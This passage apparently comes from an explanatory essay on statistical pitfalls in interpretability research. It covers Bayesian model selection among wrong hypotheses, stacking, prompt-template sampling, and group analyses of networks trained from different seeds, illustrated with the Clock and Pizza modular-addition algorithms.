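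Researchers can report the size of each effect along with the winning hypothesis. After 100 prompts, the 95% intervals are 0.30 to 0.69 for A and 2.80 to 3.19 for B. Someone who reads only "both modules serve Y, 13,000 to 1" can't tell that B's contribution is six times as large as A's. Méloux and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to report this kind of uncertainty routinely, and compare an explanation without it to a clinical trial without confidence intervals.

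A third option is to test the hypotheses on interventions not used to fit them. After estimating the two effects from single ablations, the researcher can predict the effect of ablating both modules together. The additive version of "both" predicts a drop of 3.5, and "B only" predicts 3. If the average measured drop is 3.4, the errors are 0.1 and 0.4. More prompts make the estimates of these errors more precise, but the gap between them doesn't keep growing as the log Bayes factor does. If the measured drop is 6, both hypotheses are badly wrong, however strongly the single ablations favoured one of them.

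Circuit studies often skip even the milder test of trying a circuit on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues evaluate their circuits on the same data they used to find them, and note that this is common practice.

### When every candidate is wrong

Given enough data, Bayesian model selection finds the true hypothesis if it is among the candidates. Wiring hypotheses simplify the network so heavily that usually none of the candidates is true. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyzes model selection in that case.

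Their simplest case is a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. The data contain no reason to prefer either. After *n* tosses with *x* heads, the posterior odds for 0.4 against 0.6 are

(0.4/0.6)^(2*x* − *n*).

However large *n* is, only 11 values of *x* leave both probabilities between 1% and 99%, so such moderate results become rarer as *n* grows. They occur in 27% of datasets after 1,000 tosses and in fewer than 1% after a million. In nearly all the other datasets, one of the two wrong hypotheses gets a probability above 99%, and which one it is depends on chance.

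The same thing happens with ablations. Suppose A's average effect is 0.5, but one hypothesis fixes it at 0 and the other at 1. With 100 prompts and *σ* = 1, about 65% of samples give one hypothesis a probability above 99%. That share rises to 96% with 10,000 prompts.

When both hypotheses are wrong, the method eventually favors the one that is slightly less wrong, but Yang and Zhu found that with less data it can strongly favor the worse one. When they compared heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6 for a fair coin, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, received more than 99% of the posterior probability in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. Such errors occurred in more than 1% of datasets throughout the range from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem did not arise when both hypotheses erred in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

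Yang and Zhu investigated why biologists so often get probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees, even when different analyses support different trees. In one simulation, they used a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. With sequences 10,000 sites long, a wrong tree received a probability over 99% in 16.6% of datasets.

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the dynamic causal modelling study of speech in which Penny and colleagues had found a probability of 1.00 that sound enters through the posterior temporal region. After they removed one participant whose data duplicated another's, the probability was still 1.00. They then drew new groups from the remaining 25 participants with replacement. Most groups with strong evidence pointed to the same region, but a noticeable share gave conclusive evidence for the anterior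 temporal region. Few groups gave an intermediate result.

Oelrich and colleagues found that Bayes factors in linear regression vary widely between samples if the hypotheses approximate the truth in very different ways, if each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, or if they underestimate the variation in the data. The last condition can easily arise in a network, because the researcher chooses what to treat as noise. In the example with effects fixed at 0 and 1, assuming that *σ* is 0.5 when it is 1 raises the share of extreme results at 100 prompts from 65% to 91%.

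Model selection can also go wrong when some observations are noisier than others. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted models that assumed equal noise for every observation to data that broke this assumption. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse models with more and more parameters. An ablation breaks the same assumption if its effect is steady on most prompts but varies widely on the rest.

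Yang and Zhu discuss one defence of the Bayesian method, which is that the user made the mistake by leaving the true model off the list. They are not satisfied with it, since biologists have spent decades improving their models and still can't write down the true one. For wirings, a researcher can partly repair the list by letting A's effect take any value, instead of comparing 0 with 1, and will then find the answer 0.5. A blog post about the work of Oelrich and colleagues, also called *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), makes the general point that full Bayesian inference usually works well for continuous parameters, and that discrete models can be embedded in a continuous space. This repair covers the strength of a connection but doesn't help if the list leaves out a whole module.

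A commenter on the post recommends another fix, BayesBag, which averages the posterior over many resampled datasets. The average is less extreme when the resamples favour different hypotheses. It can still be misleading, because in the coin example the share of resamples that favour one hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Weighting hypotheses by their predictions

If no candidate is true, a researcher may prefer to ask which combination of candidates predicts best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend choosing the weights *w* that maximise

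(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln Σₖ *w*ₖ p(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *H*ₖ),

where *y*₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation *i*. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. This is cross-validation with one observation held out at a time, except that the score belongs to the weighted mixture rather than to any single hypothesis.

In their first example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidates have whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grows, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the nearest candidate, which has mean 3. Stacking keeps a mixture of candidates, which predicts new data better except when the sample is very small. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 shifts the Bayesian weights towards it but leaves the stacked predictions unchanged, so stacking has an advantage when the list contains many similar wirings.

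Yao and colleagues also simulated a regression in which the largest of 15 candidate models was the true one. With large samples, stacking put all its weight on that model, but selection by model evidence did not, because the priors were unsuitable, as in the example from Fong and Holmes.

Stacking chooses weights that make the combined hypotheses predict well, so a weight is not the probability that a wiring is true. Suppose one hypothesis fixes A's effect at 0, another fixes it at 1, and the true average is 0.5. In a large sample, stacking would give each a weight of about one half. Those weights are sensible for predicting the next ablation, but they don't imply a 50% chance that A has no effect. They can also be unstable when there is little data. For a researcher who wants to know whether an arrow exists, stacking is most useful as a warning. If the evidence gives one wiring 99.9% but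 stacking divides the weight, the winner probably misses something that a rival captures.

### What counts as the sample

All the calculations with 100 prompts treated the prompts as independent draws from the task. Whether this is right depends on the claim.

| Claim about A | What the researcher has to sample |
|---|---|
| It lowers the average score on these 100 prompts | Nothing, because the average is known exactly |
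| It does so on prompts like these | Prompts |
| It does so however the task is worded | Templates |
| Networks trained this way have such a module | Networks from different seeds |

Researchers often build prompts by putting different names into a few templates, such as "When … and … went to the store". Suppose the 100 prompts come from five templates with 20 prompts each, and half of the variance in A's effect lies between templates. The effective number of independent prompts is

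*n*_eff = 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5.

For a claim about the task in general, the log Bayes factor for "both" against "B only" falls from 9.47 to −0.67. With the same drops and hypotheses, the odds go from 13,000 to 1 in favour of an effect of A to two to one against it. Adding more names wouldn't fix this. The researcher needs more templates, because even unlimited prompts from five templates provide only as much information as ten independent prompts.

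Predictive tests have the same weakness. If a researcher holds out one prompt and keeps 19 others with the same template, the held-out prompt is hardly new. Holding out a whole template at a time gives a fairer test.

Networks take the most resources to sample. Ten thousand prompts on GPT-2 small support a claim about that model, but they provide only one sample for a claim about transformers trained with the same recipe.

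### Trained networks as subjects

Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they study a group of people. Penny and colleagues applied neuroscientists' two usual methods to the speech study, and both would also work for networks trained from different seeds.

Fixed-effects selection assumes a single wiring for the whole group and adds up the log evidences. Random-effects selection lets the wiring differ and estimates how common each wiring is in the population. Stephan, Penny and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Bayesian model selection for group studies* (2009) and criticised the fixed-effects sum for ignoring outliers and differences within the group.

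Suppose a researcher compares the split and shared hypotheses in each of ten trained networks. In nine networks, the log Bayes factor favours split by 2, or about 7 to 1. In the tenth, it favours shared by 25. The fixed-effects total is 9 × 2 − 25 = −7, which favours shared by about 1,100 to 1. Without the tenth network, the total would favour split by 66 million to 1.

For a random-effects analysis, let *r* be the share of networks with split wiring, and let every value of *r* be equally probable beforehand. The likelihood of *r* is the product, over the ten networks, of

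*r* p(*D*ⱼ | split) + (1 − *r*) p(*D*ⱼ | shared),

where *D*ⱼ is the data from network *j*. The estimated share of split networks is 81%. The tenth network can count as at most one shared network, whether its log Bayes factor is 25 or 2,500. This matters because log Bayes factors usually grow with the number of prompts. Under fixed effects, a researcher who tested one network on more prompts than the others would give it more influence over the result.

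The usual summary is the exceedance probability, the probability that one wiring is more common than every other on the list. Here it is 98% for split. That figure takes for granted that the wirings differ in frequency. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* gives a correction, the protected exceedance probability:

protected = (1 − BOR) × exceedance + BOR / *K*

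*K* is the number of hypotheses. BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the posterior probability that all of them are equally common and the apparent differences are due to chance. In the example, BOR is 20%, so the protected exceedance probability is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20/2, or about 88%. Modest evidence from each of ten networks suggests which wiring is more common, but doesn't settle the question.

The software toolbox *VBA* also returns the probability of each wiring for each individual. In the example, each of the nine networks would have an 88% probability of split wiring based on its own data alone, and about 97% once the analysis includes the rest of the group. The tenth would still almost certainly have shared wiring. The researcher should examine it separately, since it may have learned a different solution or the measurement may have gone wrong.

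A fixed-effects analysis, which adds the log evidences, is still correct when a researcher tests one network on several independent sets of prompts and the hypotheses describe a wiring that stays the same across them. Assuming the same wiring is much riskier for networks trained from different seeds.

### Different solutions to the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn different algorithms from the same training data. The networks were trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights were enough to change the algorithm it learned.

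Both algorithms place the numbers around circles. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, like turning an hour hand by 2 hours and then by 4. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction. The table shows three pairs that add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre (radius = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
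| 1 and 5 | 3 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 0 and 6 | None | 0 |

The direction is half the sum, so the network can work out the answer from it. But the signal weakens as the distance between the numbers grows, and it vanishes when they are opposite each other on the circle. A Pizza network therefore combines several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. In a Clock network, the strength of the answer doesn't depend on that distance, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart.

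A researcher who assumed one constant strength for all pairs would treat the same pattern as noise. The fitted *σ* would be larger for the Pizza network, and the residual would contain the most informative part of the data.

Some networks implemented more than one algorithm in parallel. Random-effects selection assigns each network exactly one hypothesis from the list, so the list would need to include combinations of algorithms. A fixed-effects analysis would be worse for a group of networks that use different algorithms, because it assumes they all use the same one.

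Later work disputes how different the algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the various solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) challenges the original distinction more directly. Zhong and colleagues had associated uniform attention with Pizza and trainable attention with Clock. The paper compares both kinds of network and concludes that they use the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations.

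Part of this disagreement is about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. Two networks can follow the same abstract plan and still respond differently when a researcher ablates the same kind of component. In a group analysis, the researcher could put Clock and Pizza in one family to estimate how common the abstract algorithm is. The researcher would then compare the two only if they predict different results for an intervention that matters.
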